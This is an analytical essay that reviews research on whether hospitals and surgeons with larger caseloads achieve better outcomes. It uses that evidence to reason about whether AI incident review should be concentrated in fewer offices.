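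The literature began with Luft, Bunker and Enthoven's *Should operations be regionalized?* (1979), which examined 12 operations at 1,498 US hospitals. For open-heart surgery, vascular surgery, coronary bypass and a common prostate operation, hospitals that did at least 200 a year had death rates 25–41% lower than hospitals that did fewer, after adjustment for case mix. For hip replacement, hospitals that did 50 to 100 a year did almost as well as those that did 200 or more. Volume made no difference for gallbladder removal. Luft and his colleagues thought the results might be due to experience or to referrals to hospitals that already had better outcomes. A follow-up, *Does practice make perfect?* (1984), covered 550,000 patients in 15 surgical and two medical categories and also found better outcomes at high-volume hospitals.

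The best-known figures come from a team led by John Birkmeyer at Dartmouth Medical School, which studied about 2.5 million patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. According to a summary by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which helped fund the study, 4% of patients died after pancreatic cancer surgery at the busiest hospitals and 16% at the least busy. For oesophageal cancer surgery, the rates were 8% and 20%. The gap was between two and five percentage points for heart valve replacement and for surgery on abdominal aneurysms and lung, stomach and bladder cancers. It was below two points for coronary bypass, for surgery on the neck arteries to prevent strokes, and for colon and kidney cancer surgery.

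Ethan Halm, Clara Lee and Mark Chassin, of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, reviewed the research twice. Their first review, described in a workshop report from the National Academies, covered 88 studies. About 79% of those on hospital volume found a significant link between higher volume and better outcomes, and none found that higher volume did harm. They warned in that review that researchers and journals might have left negative results unpublished. Their second review, published in 2002, covered 135 studies and found the link in 71% of those on hospital volume and 69% of those on individual physicians' volume.

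The correlation has held up since then. *Assessing the hospital volume-outcome relationship in surgery* (Levaillant, Marcilly and colleagues, 2021) covers 403 studies published after 2009, of which 86.6% reported a significant relationship. That percentage doesn't measure how large the effects were or show what caused them.

### Which operations show the correlation

The correlation is strongest for difficult operations that few hospitals do often. One recent example is *Hospital Surgical Volume and Regional Disparities in Congenital Heart Surgery Outcomes*, which used South Korean insurance claims from 2002 to 2021. In the riskiest group of operations, 23% of patients died within 30 days at hospitals that did 20 or fewer congenital heart operations a year, compared with 18% at hospitals that did 21 to 40 and under 4% at busier hospitals.

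*Volume-outcome relationship and minimum volume regulations in the German hospital sector* (Hentschker, Mennicken and colleagues, 2018) found a clear relationship between patient volume and outcomes for surgery on the pancreas and oesophagus and for knee replacement, but no strong one for coronary bypass or for liver, kidney and stem cell transplants. Only 22 German hospitals transplanted livers, however, so there were few to compare.

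The link between a hospital's patient numbers and its results can depend on the treatment, even for the same disease. Surgeons can repair an aneurysm in the abdomen by opening the patient up or by threading a graft through an artery. *Volume–outcome relationships in open and endovascular repair of abdominal aortic aneurysm* (Tong, Aber and colleagues, 2021) found that busier English hospitals had fewer deaths after open repair, but found no significant relationship for the threaded graft. If busy hospitals did better only because they were richer or had healthier patients, we would expect them to have some advantage with both treatments.

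*Hospital and surgeon volume versus outcomes after colorectal cancer surgery* (Ho, Rama and colleagues, 2026) combined ten earlier reviews of bowel cancer surgery. The odds of dying after surgery were about a quarter lower at busy hospitals, but rates of leaks from the rejoined bowel and of the cancer returning locally did not differ consistently. Nearly all of the ten reviews were of critically low quality by a standard checklist.

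Studies of stomach cancer surgery conflict on whether busier hospitals have lower mortality. *Current Trends in Volume and Surgical Outcomes in Gastric Cancer* (Marano, Verre and colleagues, 2023) describes a Japanese study of 145,523 patients in which mortality was 1.9% at the least busy third of hospitals, 1.0% at the middle third and 0.5% at the busiest third. In a French study, mortality ranged from 4.3% to 10.2% across volume groups and was 7.9% at hospitals that did at least 60 operations a year. After the Netherlands set a minimum volume, an early study of 250 patients found that surgeons removed lymph nodes properly in 93% of cases, up from 21%, but that mortality did not fall. A later comparison of about 7,200 Dutch patients did find lower mortality, so the first study may have been too small to detect the difference.

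The newest pooled analysis, *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Postoperative Outcomes for Esophagectomy and Gastrectomy* (2026), found that patients at busier hospitals had a death rate about 17% lower over the longer term. There is no agreed threshold for how busy a hospital should be. The Dutch minimum is 20 stomach operations a year. A recent review proposed 100, which Mantziari, Bencivenga and Rouvelas (2026), in *Gastric cancer surgery centralization under scrutiny*, call unrealistic for most Western countries.

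### Learning by doing

If practice explains the correlation, it should be strongest for difficult operations, as it is. The gap should also narrow as a procedure becomes routine and even hospitals with few patients gain experience. The Mount Sinai reviewers reported this too, and concluded that volume may matter most when a new technology is starting to spread. AI incident review is at about that stage, which is a point in favour of concentrating it early.

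Most of the studies, however, count cases per year, while a learning curve covers all the cases someone has ever handled. Norman Hertzer, a vascular surgeon at the National Academies workshop, pointed out that low-volume surgeons include both the newly trained and veterans cutting down before retirement. A link with annual volume might therefore mean that surgeons need to stay in practice, and the research could not show whether a provider that was once busy had to stay busy. If incident reviewers also lose skill without regular practice, a body with six cases a year might never become good, however long it existed.

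Svarts, Thorell and Engwall (2022), in *Volume creates value*, used unusually complete records of 52,703 obesity operations at 51 Swedish hospitals. For every additional 100 operations a year, the odds of a complication during surgery were 22% lower and the odds of one in the following month were 13% lower. Operations, which averaged 69 minutes, were also 17 minutes shorter, although this effect was very strong at some hospitals and negligible at others. Organisations evidently don't all learn the same amount from the same number of cases. But Svarts and colleagues assumed from the start that volume improves results, so their study can't rule out that better hospitals attracted more patients.

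### Selective referral

Luft tested that possibility in 1980 with a statistical method designed to separate the effect of volume on outcomes from the effect of outcomes on volume. According to a literature review quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Does practice make perfect?*, the effect of good outcomes on volume appeared to be stronger. A 1988 study by Hughes and colleagues found strong effects in both directions.

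Selective referral alone can produce the whole correlation. Suppose that Hospital A has a mortality of 5% and Hospital B 10%, and that neither rate depends on how many patients the hospital treats. Local doctors know that A is better, so they send 300 patients a year to A and 100 to B. Fifteen patients die at A and ten at B, or 6.25% of the 400. The busier hospital is safer, so volume and mortality are correlated. If the government closes B and A treats everyone, 20 patients die and average mortality falls to 5%, even though the extra patients haven't made A's staff more skilled.

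Other causes could produce the same starting figures. B's patients might be sicker, with a 10% risk of dying wherever they went. Or practice might account for the entire gap, with mortality halving each time the number of patients triples. In that case, mortality at either hospital would fall to about 4.2% if it had all 400 patients and time to learn.

| Why B's mortality is twice A's | Deaths with both open | Deaths with only A open | Deaths with only B open |
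|---|---|---|---|
| A is better at any volume | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| B's patients are sicker | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Practice accounts for the gap | 25 | 17 | 17 |

Whether concentrating operations saves lives depends on what produces the correlation, so Luft, Bunker and Enthoven went too far when they wrote that their data supported concentrating certain operations "regardless of the explanation". If the two hospitals are equally good and only their patients differ, closing B saves nobody. If A is simply better, concentration saves lives only when A stays open.

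Governments that want to concentrate incident review should worry most about the top row. When reviewers differ in skill and do not improve with volume, concentration helps only if the cases go to the better reviewer, and someone has to know beforehand which one that is. Choosing between A and B by coin toss would lead to 30 deaths on average, up from 25, because most patients were already going to the better hospital. Doctors could send them there because they had seen how earlier patients fared. AI incident reviewers have no comparable record, and a new agency has no record at all. A test on constructed incidents could supply one, but the government would have to run it before moving the cases.

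### Case mix and the limits of adjustment

Researchers usually try to adjust statistically for differences between patients. They estimate each patient's risk of death from their records, then check whether volume still predicts deaths. Hentschker and colleagues, for example, adjusted for age, sex, main diagnosis, whether the admission was planned, whether it fell on a weekend or holiday, and a score covering 17 other illnesses.

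Adjustment of this kind can remove only the influence of factors that the records measure well. Hospital billing data capture frailty poorly, as the epidemiologist Colin Begg told the National Academies workshop, so adjusting with them can't remove its influence. Detailed clinical records are better, but more than half of the 403 studies that Levaillant and colleagues collected used administrative databases. Shahian and Normand (2003), in *The volume-outcome relationship*, judged that poor data, inadequate risk adjustment and faulty statistics had compromised many of the studies published by then.

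It is hard to say how much this matters. In the 2002 review by Halm and colleagues, studies that adjusted with clinical data were less likely to find a significant relationship than those that used administrative data, which suggests that cruder adjustment leaves some of the patients' differences in the result. Studies with no adjustment would then be expected to find a relationship more often, but Levaillant and colleagues found the opposite. Of the 25 unadjusted studies, 20% found no relationship, compared with 12.6% of the adjusted ones. The studies cover different operations, so neither comparison shows how better adjustment would change any one study's result.

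Hidden differences between patients can also make busy hospitals look worse than they are. Huguet, Joutard and colleagues (2022), in *What underlies the observed hospital volume-outcome relationship?*, found that busier French hospitals tended to treat more severely ill ovarian cancer patients. *Selective-referral and unobserved patient heterogeneity* concluded that unrecorded severity had hidden part of the benefit of practice in treating hip fractures.

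Skilled hospitals also keep different records, which makes comparison harder. Huguet and colleagues note that busy centres are more likely to establish correctly how far a cancer has spread. If a quiet hospital misses some of the spread, its patients look healthier in the records than they are, and adjusting for severity makes the hospital look worse than it should. Incident review could have the same problem, because a reviewer who discovers that a case filed as minor was serious makes the whole caseload look harder.

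Even perfect adjustment for differences between patients would not remove the effect of selective referral. In the example where A is better at any volume, A would still have half of B's mortality if their patients were identical. Separating the effect of practice from that of referral requires a natural experiment.

### Equipment, staff and organisation

Busy hospitals also differ from quiet ones in ways that have little to do with repetition. In the French data, the ten busiest hospitals treated an average of 16 ovarian cancer patients in 2012, while the other 64 averaged three. The busy ones had three times as many surgeons and operating rooms, and 70% of them were teaching hospitals, compared with about 5% of the rest. Marano and colleagues even claim that organisational skills and good internal protocols, rather than volume, improve patients' outcomes.

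The evidence that differences in care explain the better results at busy hospitals is incomplete. In one study of heart attack patients cited at the National Academies workshop, appropriate treatment such as aspirin and beta-blockers explained about a third of the survival advantage at these hospitals. Begg and his colleagues expected better use of chemotherapy to explain the advantage in colon cancer, but found that it did not. A 2015 review by Mesman and colleagues found only 27 studies that looked for such explanations, and in ten of them, differences in treatment or organisation explained part of the relationship. The review is listed in the Danish Health Authority's *Bilagsrapport Højere kvalitet gennem samling af komplekse specialiserede funktioner*, an appendix to a report on concentrating specialised care.

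When a protocol explains busy hospitals' advantage, other hospitals can copy it and keep their patients. Arnold Milstein, a physician at the workshop, doubted that copying would close the gap. He thought regular use of physical and mental skills might still matter after quiet hospitals had learned the "tricks" of the busy ones. Incident review raises a similar question of whether shared records and common methods would do as much good as a central body.

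Huguet and colleagues tried to separate two skills that doctors might learn from experience, operating and choosing a treatment. Some ovarian cancer patients do better with chemotherapy before surgery, and doctors disagree about which ones. The French model predicted that moving all patients to busy hospitals would raise the rate of complete tumour removal by 15.5 percentage points. If busy hospitals made only the treatment decisions and patients stayed where they were, the rate would still rise by 8.3 points, just over half as much. By analogy, an experienced AI review body could advise on how to investigate each incident while other bodies did the work. I would be wary of the exact figures, since they come from a model of a few hundred patients, and a simpler version that left out the choice of treatment found no effect from the number of patients a hospital treats.

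### Chance in small hospitals

German hospitals that operated on the pancreas in 2007 did about 13 of these operations each on average, and about 10% of the patients died. If every hospital had done exactly 13 operations with the same true risk of 10%, chance alone would still have produced large differences between them. In any one year, about a quarter of the hospitals would have no deaths, while 13% would lose at least three patients, a mortality of 23% or more.

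Chance gives small hospitals most of the very good and very bad records, though it doesn't make them worse on average. If researchers choose the dividing line between "busy" and "quiet" hospitals after seeing the data, they can make this noise look like a pattern. Studies do define the groups differently. Ho and colleagues cite a review whose studies put hospitals doing 10 to 61 operations a year in the low-volume group and hospitals doing 19 to 201 in the high-volume group, so a hospital that did 40 could have been in either.

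Many analyses also treat patients at the same hospital as independent evidence, although they share its staff and equipment. Ignoring this clustering tends to exaggerate the relationship between volume and outcomes, according to 2 Minute Medicine's summary of a 2012 reanalysis. The reanalysis, *Hospital procedure volume should not be used as a measure of surgical quality*, used records of 261,412 US patients who had one of four operations. Volume did not significantly predict deaths, even for pancreatic surgery, and patients' characteristics accounted for most of the risk, as Physician's Weekly reported. A single year of data can't overturn several hundred other studies, but it suggests that some of their results are less certain than reported.

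Chance also makes it hard to identify the better reviewer beforehand. If one incident reviewer misses 20% of real problems and another misses 30%, each would need to review about 290 test cases with a known problem to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, so a dozen famous incidents would be far too few.

### Whether experience belongs to the surgeon or the hospital

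Birkmeyer's team returned to the Medicare data in *Surgeon volume and operative mortality in the United States* (2003), which covered 474,108 patients and eight operations. For all eight, patients were more likely to die if their surgeon rarely performed the operation than if their surgeon performed it often. Their odds of death were 1.24 times as high for lung surgery and 3.61 times as high for pancreatic surgery. Differences in surgeon volume accounted for all of the apparent advantage of busy hospitals in aortic valve replacement, about half of it in coronary bypass, and a quarter in lung surgery. The number of cases each investigator handles may therefore matter more than a review agency's total.

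A higher caseload for an individual doctor is not always linked to lower mortality. *The volume–outcome relationship for hip fractures* pooled four studies and found no significant link between surgeons' volume and deaths in hospital. For the procedure that opens blocked heart arteries with a small balloon, *The relationship between procedural volume and patient outcomes for percutaneous coronary interventions* cites earlier reviews that linked lower mortality to busy hospitals but not to busy operators. Busy operators' patients did have fewer major heart complications.

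Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, tested whether cardiac surgeons' skill carries over between hospitals, using data on surgeons, some of whom worked at more than one. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly with the number of operations the surgeon had recently done there, but not with the number done elsewhere. According to the abstract quoted by Healthcare Economist (2009), Huckman and Pisano had preliminary evidence that the reason was familiarity with the hospital's own assets. Those assets could include the team and the equipment.

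General talent can't easily explain this result, since a talented surgeon should do well everywhere. Selective referral might still explain part of it, if surgeons bring more of their patients to the hospital where their results are best. But if Huckman and Pisano are right, an AI review agency that hired experienced investigators from developers and outside evaluators would not immediately get the performance they showed in their old jobs.

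Whether a single body has an advantage also depends on what investigators need to know well. If they need to know the agency's own tools and colleagues, a single permanent body has an advantage over temporary panels. If they need to know a particular developer's logs, models and engineers, an investigator who has spent two years on one company's incidents may judge that company's next incident better than a generalist who has seen more cases. Dividing the work by company would then build more useful experience, though it is a poor way to find weaknesses that several companies share.

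## Hospital closures and other natural experiments

When a regional government closes a cancer clinic to save money, its patients go to the nearest clinics, which become busier for a reason unrelated to their quality. If survival at those clinics then improves more than in regions that closed no clinics, selective referral can't explain the improvement, because nobody chose the busier clinics for their results.

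Economists use such a closure as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the number of cases and affects outcomes in no other way. Avdic, Lundborg and Vikström (2014) applied this method to Swedish cancer surgery in *Learning-by-doing in a highly skilled profession when stakes are high*. After a closure, the natural logarithm of the number of operations at the region's remaining clinics rose by 0.167 compared with other regions, an increase of about 18%. The share of patients alive four years after surgery rose by 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. Dividing 0.012 by 0.167 gives 0.072, the estimated rise in that share for each one-unit rise in the logarithm. Doubling the number of operations adds 0.693 to its logarithm, so the estimated effect of doubling on four-year survival is 0.072 × 0.693, or about five percentage points.

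That simple estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Some regions closed large clinics and others small ones, so Avdic and colleagues also let the rise in volume differ between regions, which made the estimate much more precise.

### When the method works

A closure has to change volume noticeably, because the estimate divides the change in survival by the change in volume, and dividing by a very small number makes chance variation look like a large effect. The closure's timing also has to be unrelated to other changes in patients' health or in the quality of care. If regions tended to close clinics just as their populations were becoming healthier, survival would have improved even without the closures.

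The hardest assumption to verify is that the closure affects outcomes only through volume. If patients from the closed clinic are healthier than the receiving clinic's existing patients, average survival rises even if no one becomes more skilled. The best surgeons may also move with the patients, or the busier clinic may buy new equipment. Crowding could hide a real gain from practice by worsening care. Researchers can look for signs of these problems but can't rule them out.

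Even a sound estimate applies only to clinics that became busier, and only to increases of about the same size. The effect of an 18% rise is weak evidence of what happens when a caseload grows sixfold.

Good instruments are rare where private hospitals compete. Two US studies found that higher volume improved survival after heart surgery. One used the number of nearby hospitals as its instrument, and the other used patients' distance from hospitals. But as Avdic and colleagues point out, private hospitals choose locations partly based on the patients and competitors already there, so their locations may depend on quality.

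### Swedish cancer clinics

Sweden's 21 regions run almost all of its hospitals. In 2000 the national government passed a law that forbade them to run deficits, and many regions discussed closing clinics. Only some did, depending on how local political negotiations turned out. *Estimating returns to hospital volume* (Avdic, Lundborg and Vikström, 2019) used these decisions to study more than 100,000 operations for breast, prostate and bowel cancer. The 2014 working paper version counted seven closures and two reopenings between 1998 and 2007.

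In the published version, doubling a clinic's annual operations raised the probability of surviving four years by an average of 2.9 percentage points, according to a passage quoted by Healthcare Economist. The working paper reported a gain of 4.8 points, apparently by treating a coefficient on a natural logarithm as the effect of doubling. The correct conversion gives 3.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 5.8. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

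The published article also gives the effect as an elasticity of about −0.12, which means that doubling the number of operations cuts mortality by about 8%. Many of these patients would have died within four years however good their surgeon was, so avoidable deaths may have fallen by a larger percentage.

The working paper's result for repeat operations is more relevant to an incident reviewer's work. About 8% of patients had another cancer operation within three years, sometimes because the surgeon had missed a tumour that had already spread. Doubling volume cut that figure by about 2.4 percentage points, although the confidence interval nearly reaches zero. Volume had no clear effect on readmissions or length of stay.

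Avdic and colleagues checked the most obvious alternative explanations. Swedish patients normally go to a designated hospital near their home, so they could exclude patients from areas where clinics had closed or reopened, leaving only those who would have gone to the same hospital anyway. The estimated gain from doubling fell only slightly, from 3.8 to 3.3 points, so an influx of healthier patients can't account for most of it. Heart surgery at the same hospitals neither grew nor improved after the cancer closures, which counts against a general improvement in management. The busier clinics did not use surgical robots significantly more often, and allowing for patients' travel distance made almost no difference.

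The raw correlation in the Swedish data implies a gain of about 4.0 points for each doubling, only slightly more than the natural experiment does. Selective referral therefore seems to explain little of the correlation in Sweden. That is plausible, since 86% of the patients had surgery at their designated hospital and a good clinic had few ways to attract more. Selective referral may matter more in countries where patients and doctors choose the hospital.

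The gains also appeared larger for more difficult surgery. Doubling the volume raised estimated survival by 4.6 points for bowel cancer, 4.1 for prostate cancer and 1.2 for breast cancer, which is generally the simplest of the three to operate on. None of these estimates differs significantly from zero, and the interval for bowel cancer runs from a loss of seven points to a gain of 16. This pattern is therefore only weak evidence that harder tasks leave more to learn.

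### Whether the surgeons or the hospitals learned

Daniel Avdic attributes most of the improvement to surgeons getting more practice. *The volume-outcome relationship in healthcare* (2019), his summary for the Swedish research organisation SNS, reports that each surgeon performed on average 25% more operations a year after the closures. According to the working paper, the number of surgeons did not rise significantly at the hospitals that took the extra patients. Of the surgeons at hospitals that lost their cancer clinic, 69% stayed where they were and 18% moved to another hospital in the region. Those who moved within the region made up only 2.4% of the surgeons at the receiving hospitals. They earned slightly less than their new colleagues, so they were probably not an elite.

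These staff figures are less reassuring than they look. The surgeon category includes anaesthetists and emergency doctors, and the average hospital had about 83 people in it, so 2.4% is two people. If both operated on cancer, they could have made a noticeable difference to a small team.

Comparing hospitals with high and low staff turnover gives more direct evidence. If a hospital learns as an organisation, for example through better routines, it should keep improving with volume even when individual surgeons leave. If the surgeons themselves learn, the hospital loses some of its experience each time one leaves. Avdic and colleagues found that survival rose steeply with volume at hospitals with low turnover but did not rise at hospitals with high turnover.

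This comparison used ordinary year-to-year changes in volume, so it is more open to other explanations than the closures are. Hospitals that keep losing surgeons may have other problems that stop them improving. Low turnover also gives colleagues time to get used to each other, so the result fits Huckman and Pisano's finding that part of a heart surgeon's skill does not carry over to other hospitals. Either way, an AI review agency whose investigators left for industry after two years would gain little from a large caseload.

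The same kind of analysis suggested that the benefit of extra volume levels off at about 140 operations a year. Half the Swedish clinics did fewer than about 130, so many might have improved by doing more.

### Moving patients to better clinics

Avdic and colleagues excluded patients who had to change hospitals, but Iversen (2022), in *Worth the trip?*, studied such patients. Denmark closed more than half of its breast cancer clinics between 2000 and 2011, and Iversen followed outcomes for 9,790 patients living in municipalities that lost their nearest clinic. After the closures, patients spent fewer days in hospital and more of them had modern breast-conserving surgery. Their health did not suffer, and the clinics that took them did not become crowded.

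Iversen's analysis suggests that the extra volume at the remaining clinics mattered less than patients' move to better ones. Suppose a clinic with 30 patients a year closes and a clinic with 300 takes them all. The larger clinic's volume rises by only 10%, which at the Swedish elasticity would cut its mortality by about 1%, while the 30 patients who moved benefit from the whole difference in quality between the two clinics.

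The Danish and Swedish results are therefore compatible. The Danish result concerns patients who changed clinics, and the Swedish one patients whose own clinic became busier. They also measure different outcomes, since a clinic can adopt a newer technique without years of repetition, while four-year survival depends on much else. Even in the Swedish study, breast surgery had the smallest estimated gain from volume. Iversen's finding means that most of the benefit came from picking the right clinics to keep open. Experience may still have mattered, because those clinics may have become better by treating more patients in earlier years.

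Closures can help some patients and harm others. In *Does Health-Care Consolidation Harm Patients?*, Avdic, Lundborg and Vikström (2024) studied areas of Sweden that lost a maternity ward, using records of all the country's hospital births from 1990 to 2004. Fewer babies showed signs of distress before birth, and fewer newborns were injured. Avdic and colleagues attribute both improvements to births moving from small wards to larger and better ones. But more mothers were injured during delivery, mainly because the remaining wards were overcrowded. Longer journeys had no distinguishable effect.

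The closures would have looked like a success in a study that measured only the health of newborns. Incident review could have a similar problem if a central office investigated major incidents well but left near misses waiting. Its published investigations would look better than before, and few people would see the problems left in the backlog.

### Hospitals that grew without a closure

Most hospitals grow gradually, for unrecorded reasons. In *Influence of trends in hospital volume over time on patient outcomes*, Payet, Polazzi and colleagues (2020) examined 759,928 patients who had one of ten procedures at 694 French hospitals between 2010 and 2014. They grouped hospitals by whether the number of each procedure was rising, falling or stable, and tested whether deaths, repeat operations and unplanned readmissions differed between the groups or changed over time.

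Growth did not consistently improve outcomes. For removal of part of the colon, the death rate at growing hospitals was 1.04 times that at stable ones, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.17. There were about 120 comparisons, covering ten procedures, three outcomes, two groups of hospitals and two questions about each. About six would be statistically significant by chance alone, and Payet and colleagues report ten. Five of the ten fit what learning by doing would predict, including a fall in deaths after oesophageal surgery at hospitals that did more of it. The other five point the opposite way, including a finding that patients who had pancreatic surgery were more likely to die at growing hospitals.

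The French study contradicts the Swedish one less than it appears to. If a hospital's volume rose by half, the Swedish elasticity would imply a death rate about 5% lower, and the French estimate for colon surgery is too imprecise to rule that out. The French data also cover deaths within 30 days, while the Swedish data cover four years. Payet and colleagues could not tell whether hospitals grew by hiring more surgeons, in which case no individual surgeon would have had more practice. They also adjusted for how many procedures each hospital did, which might have removed part of the effect they were looking for.

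They suggest two other reasons why learning might not have shown up. French hospitals had performed many of these procedures for so long that they might have finished learning before 2010, and five years may be too short for extra volume to take effect. Because AI incident review is much newer than these procedures, a null result for established surgery is limited evidence against learning in AI incident review.

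An instrument can also give estimates that are too imprecise to settle the question. In *Hospital volume and outcomes after code-defined inpatient ventral hernia repair*, Hassan, Omran and colleagues (2026) analysed 85,426 US hospital stays for abdominal wall hernia repair. They first adjusted statistically for differences between patients and hospitals. They then used how common such repairs were at other hospitals in the same part of the country that year as an instrument. The table shows the estimated effect of ten more recorded cases a year, with 95% confidence intervals.

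| Outcome | Adjusted estimate | Instrumental-variable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | −0.053 points (−0.095 to −0.011) | −0.020 points (−0.090 to 0.050) |
| Any severe complication or death | −0.092 points (−0.194 to 0.010) | −0.010 points (−0.160 to 0.140) |
| Length of stay | +0.127 days (0.089 to 0.166) | +0.129 days (0.073 to 0.184) |
| Charges | +3.1% | +3.1% |

With adjustment alone, patients at busier hospitals were slightly less likely to die. The instrumental-variable estimate is smaller and no longer significant. Its interval includes both zero and the full adjusted effect, so we can't conclude that selective referral produced the adjusted result. Busier hospitals had longer stays and higher charges under both methods.

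The instrument is also less convincing than a closure. Parts of the country where hernia repair is common may differ in their resources and in when hospitals transfer patients, and either difference could affect outcomes directly. The measure of volume has problems too. The database covers about one in five hospital stays, so ten recorded cases probably represent about 50 real ones, and it omits most repairs that did not require admission. A hospital that sent more patients home the same day would therefore look less experienced than it was. Hassan and colleagues conclude that their data are not evidence for or against sending difficult cases to experienced teams.

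### Rules that set a minimum caseload

Governments can also concentrate work by allowing a hospital to perform a procedure only if it handles a minimum number of cases. In simulations by Avdic and his co-authors, a minimum of 70 cancer operations a year would raise survival by one percentage point and eliminate 30% of clinics, according to Healthcare Economist. The blog's author thought the rule would work badly in practice because junior surgeons would get fewer chances to operate and waiting times might grow. Avdic has estimated that concentrating cancer surgery nationally could save about 100 lives a year, but warned that too much concentration could overload staff and harm other patients. He also cautioned against applying the results automatically to other kinds of care (SNS's *Concentration of cancer surgery in fewer clinics improves the quality of care*).

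Germany has had minimum volumes for some hospital procedures since 2004. By July 2022 it had decided on annual minimums of 26 for oesophageal surgery, 20 for pancreatic surgery, 50 for knee replacement and 100 for breast cancer surgery, some to be phased in. The rules once relied heavily on proof that volume causes better outcomes, which led to lawsuits. Since the end of 2017, evidence of a likely relationship has been enough, as Scharfe, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues (2023) explain in *The effect of minimum volume standards in hospitals (MIVOS)*, the protocol for a review of such rules.

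Little good research tests whether minimum volume rules work. Many studies compare one measurement before a rule with one after it, so they can't separate the rule's effect from an existing trend. The completed review, *The effect of minimum volume standards in hospitals (MIVOS)* (Pieper, Mathes and colleagues, 2025), was meant to include only studies with a comparison group or at least three measurements on each side of the change. In the protocol, the team expected 25 to 30 studies to qualify. *Development of a core outcome set for studies on centralization* (Pfisterer-Heise, Scharfe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team found nine among the 192 it read in full.

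In May 2024 the project concluded that there was still insufficient evidence that minimum volumes work, although preliminary results suggested that they might improve care (Brandenburg Medical School's *Final symposium in Berlin* (2024)). IQWiG, Germany's institute for assessing the quality and efficiency of health care, found no studies that could show whether they work for difficult oesophageal operations. Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues are more positive about centralisation in general and cite extensive evidence that it reduces deaths, particularly in cancer surgery and the care of newborns. These conclusions differ partly because setting a minimum volume can fail to centralise care.

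Hospitals may respond to a minimum-volume threshold by operating more. IQWiG's 2012 rapid review found that volume had increased across hospitals while the number of hospitals stayed the same. Scharfe and colleagues see this as a sign that some hospitals may perform operations their patients don't need to reach the minimum. Review bodies could raise their caseloads even more easily. An office that had to handle 50 incidents a year to keep its licence could get there by counting trivial events, and its investigators would then get practice on the cases they learn least from.

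### What a merger of review offices would change

Suppose six offices each have five investigators and review ten AI incidents a year. If the government merges the offices and keeps everyone, no investigator gets more cases. The Swedish cancer results would then give no reason to expect much improvement, since that gain seems to have come from individual surgeons operating more often.

Keeping only ten investigators would triple each person's caseload. At the Swedish elasticity, errors would fall by about 12%, so investigators who had missed 30% of real problems would miss about 26%. This is a rough guess because the elasticity comes from much smaller increases in caseload and from a job with better feedback. It also assumes that ten people can handle the work. The Swedish surgeons apparently coped with 25% more operations, but some of the maternity wards did not cope with their extra births.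 Cutting staff gives the remaining investigators more practice but makes overload more likely, so a merger has to leave each of them with more cases and enough time for each one.

Iversen's evidence suggests that which office took over would matter more. If the best of the six missed 20% of problems and the average office missed 30%, sending every case to the best one would cut misses by a third, provided it could expand without getting worse. Combining the staff of all six would leave the average at 30%.

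The French results suggest that even a good merger is unlikely to produce a clear improvement within a few years. With 60 cases a year, a fall in misses from 30% to 26% would be impossible to distinguish from luck. The US hernia results suggest that a larger office might also spend more time and money on each case without clearly making fewer serious mistakes.

These studies examined where patients had surgery, so none measured the value of an independent second opinion on the surgeon's decisions. Merging review offices could remove such second opinions. Merging every office on the same day would also rule out the kind of comparison the Swedish study used, between regions that closed clinics and regions that kept them open. A government could preserve that comparison by first merging a few offices chosen at random, then giving the merged and separate offices the same test cases.

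## Mammogram readers: caseload, missed cancers and false alarms

Radiologists who read screening mammograms, which are breast X-rays for women without symptoms, find fewer than ten cancers in every thousand women. Their work resembles incident review more than surgery does, because they have to pick out a few real problems from many harmless cases, while a surgeon usually starts with a patient who is known to be ill. They can miss a cancer or call back a healthy woman. One reader makes each decision, and countries with good cancer registries can later find out which women had cancer. Researchers therefore have a much better record of mammogram readers' performance than anyone has for AI incident reviewers.

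But readers don't have to explain what caused a cancer or recommend changes, so their results are more relevant to sorting incident reports than to investigating them.

### How to score a reader

Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 to a mammogram every two years. Holen, Hofvind and colleagues (2026), in *Kvalitetsstatus i Mammografiprogrammet*, report that in 2024 and 2025 the programme recalled 3.3% of the women it screened for further tests and found cancer in 0.63%. Another 0.20% developed an interval cancer, meaning one that doctors diagnose after a clear result but before the next invitation. (That figure covers women screened in 2022 and 2023, because it takes two years to collect.) For 10,000 women, these rates give:

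| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 63 | 267 | 330 |
| Not recalled | 20 | 9,650 | 9,670 |
| Total | 83 | 9,917 | 10,000 |

The recall rate is the share of all women the programme calls back, 3.3%. Sensitivity is the share of cancers it catches, 63 out of 83, or 76%; the other 20 are missed. Specificity is the share of women without cancer it correctly leaves alone, 9,650 out of 9,917, or 97.3%; the other 267 are false alarms. The positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer, 63 out of 330, or 19%. The percentage of correct decisions would be useless as a score, since a programme that recalled nobody would be right about 99.2% of women.

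Positive predictive value, the share of flagged mammograms that turn out to be cancer, depends on how common cancer is as well as on the reader's skill. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be 97% if half the women had cancer and about 2% if cancer were a tenth as common as it is. Comparing two incident reviewers by the share of their flags that prove justified is therefore unfair unless real problems are equally common in their caseloads.

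Sensitivity depends on what counts as a miss. Some interval cancers grow after the mammogram, so no reader could have seen them. When Norwegian radiologists re-examined earlier images in 2024, they classed only 8% of the interval cancers as missed. But *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* cites studies in which up to half of cancers showed some sign on an earlier mammogram, from minor, harmless-looking marks to obvious tumours. Anyone who re-examines an AI near miss after a later disaster will have the same difficulty deciding what the first reviewer should have noticed.

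### What busier readers do better

In England, readers with larger caseloads raise fewer false alarms and find about as many cancers. In *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes*, Cornford, Cheung and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 759 readers who examined 6.1 million women's mammograms between 2014 and 2017. They estimated with a model that someone who reads 2,000 cases a year recalls 5.8% of women for further tests, compared with 5.3% at 5,000 cases and 4.5% at 10,000. Across that range, the number of cancers found rose only from 7.6 to 7.7 per 1,000 women, so false alarms fell by about a quarter, from roughly 50 to 37 per 1,000.

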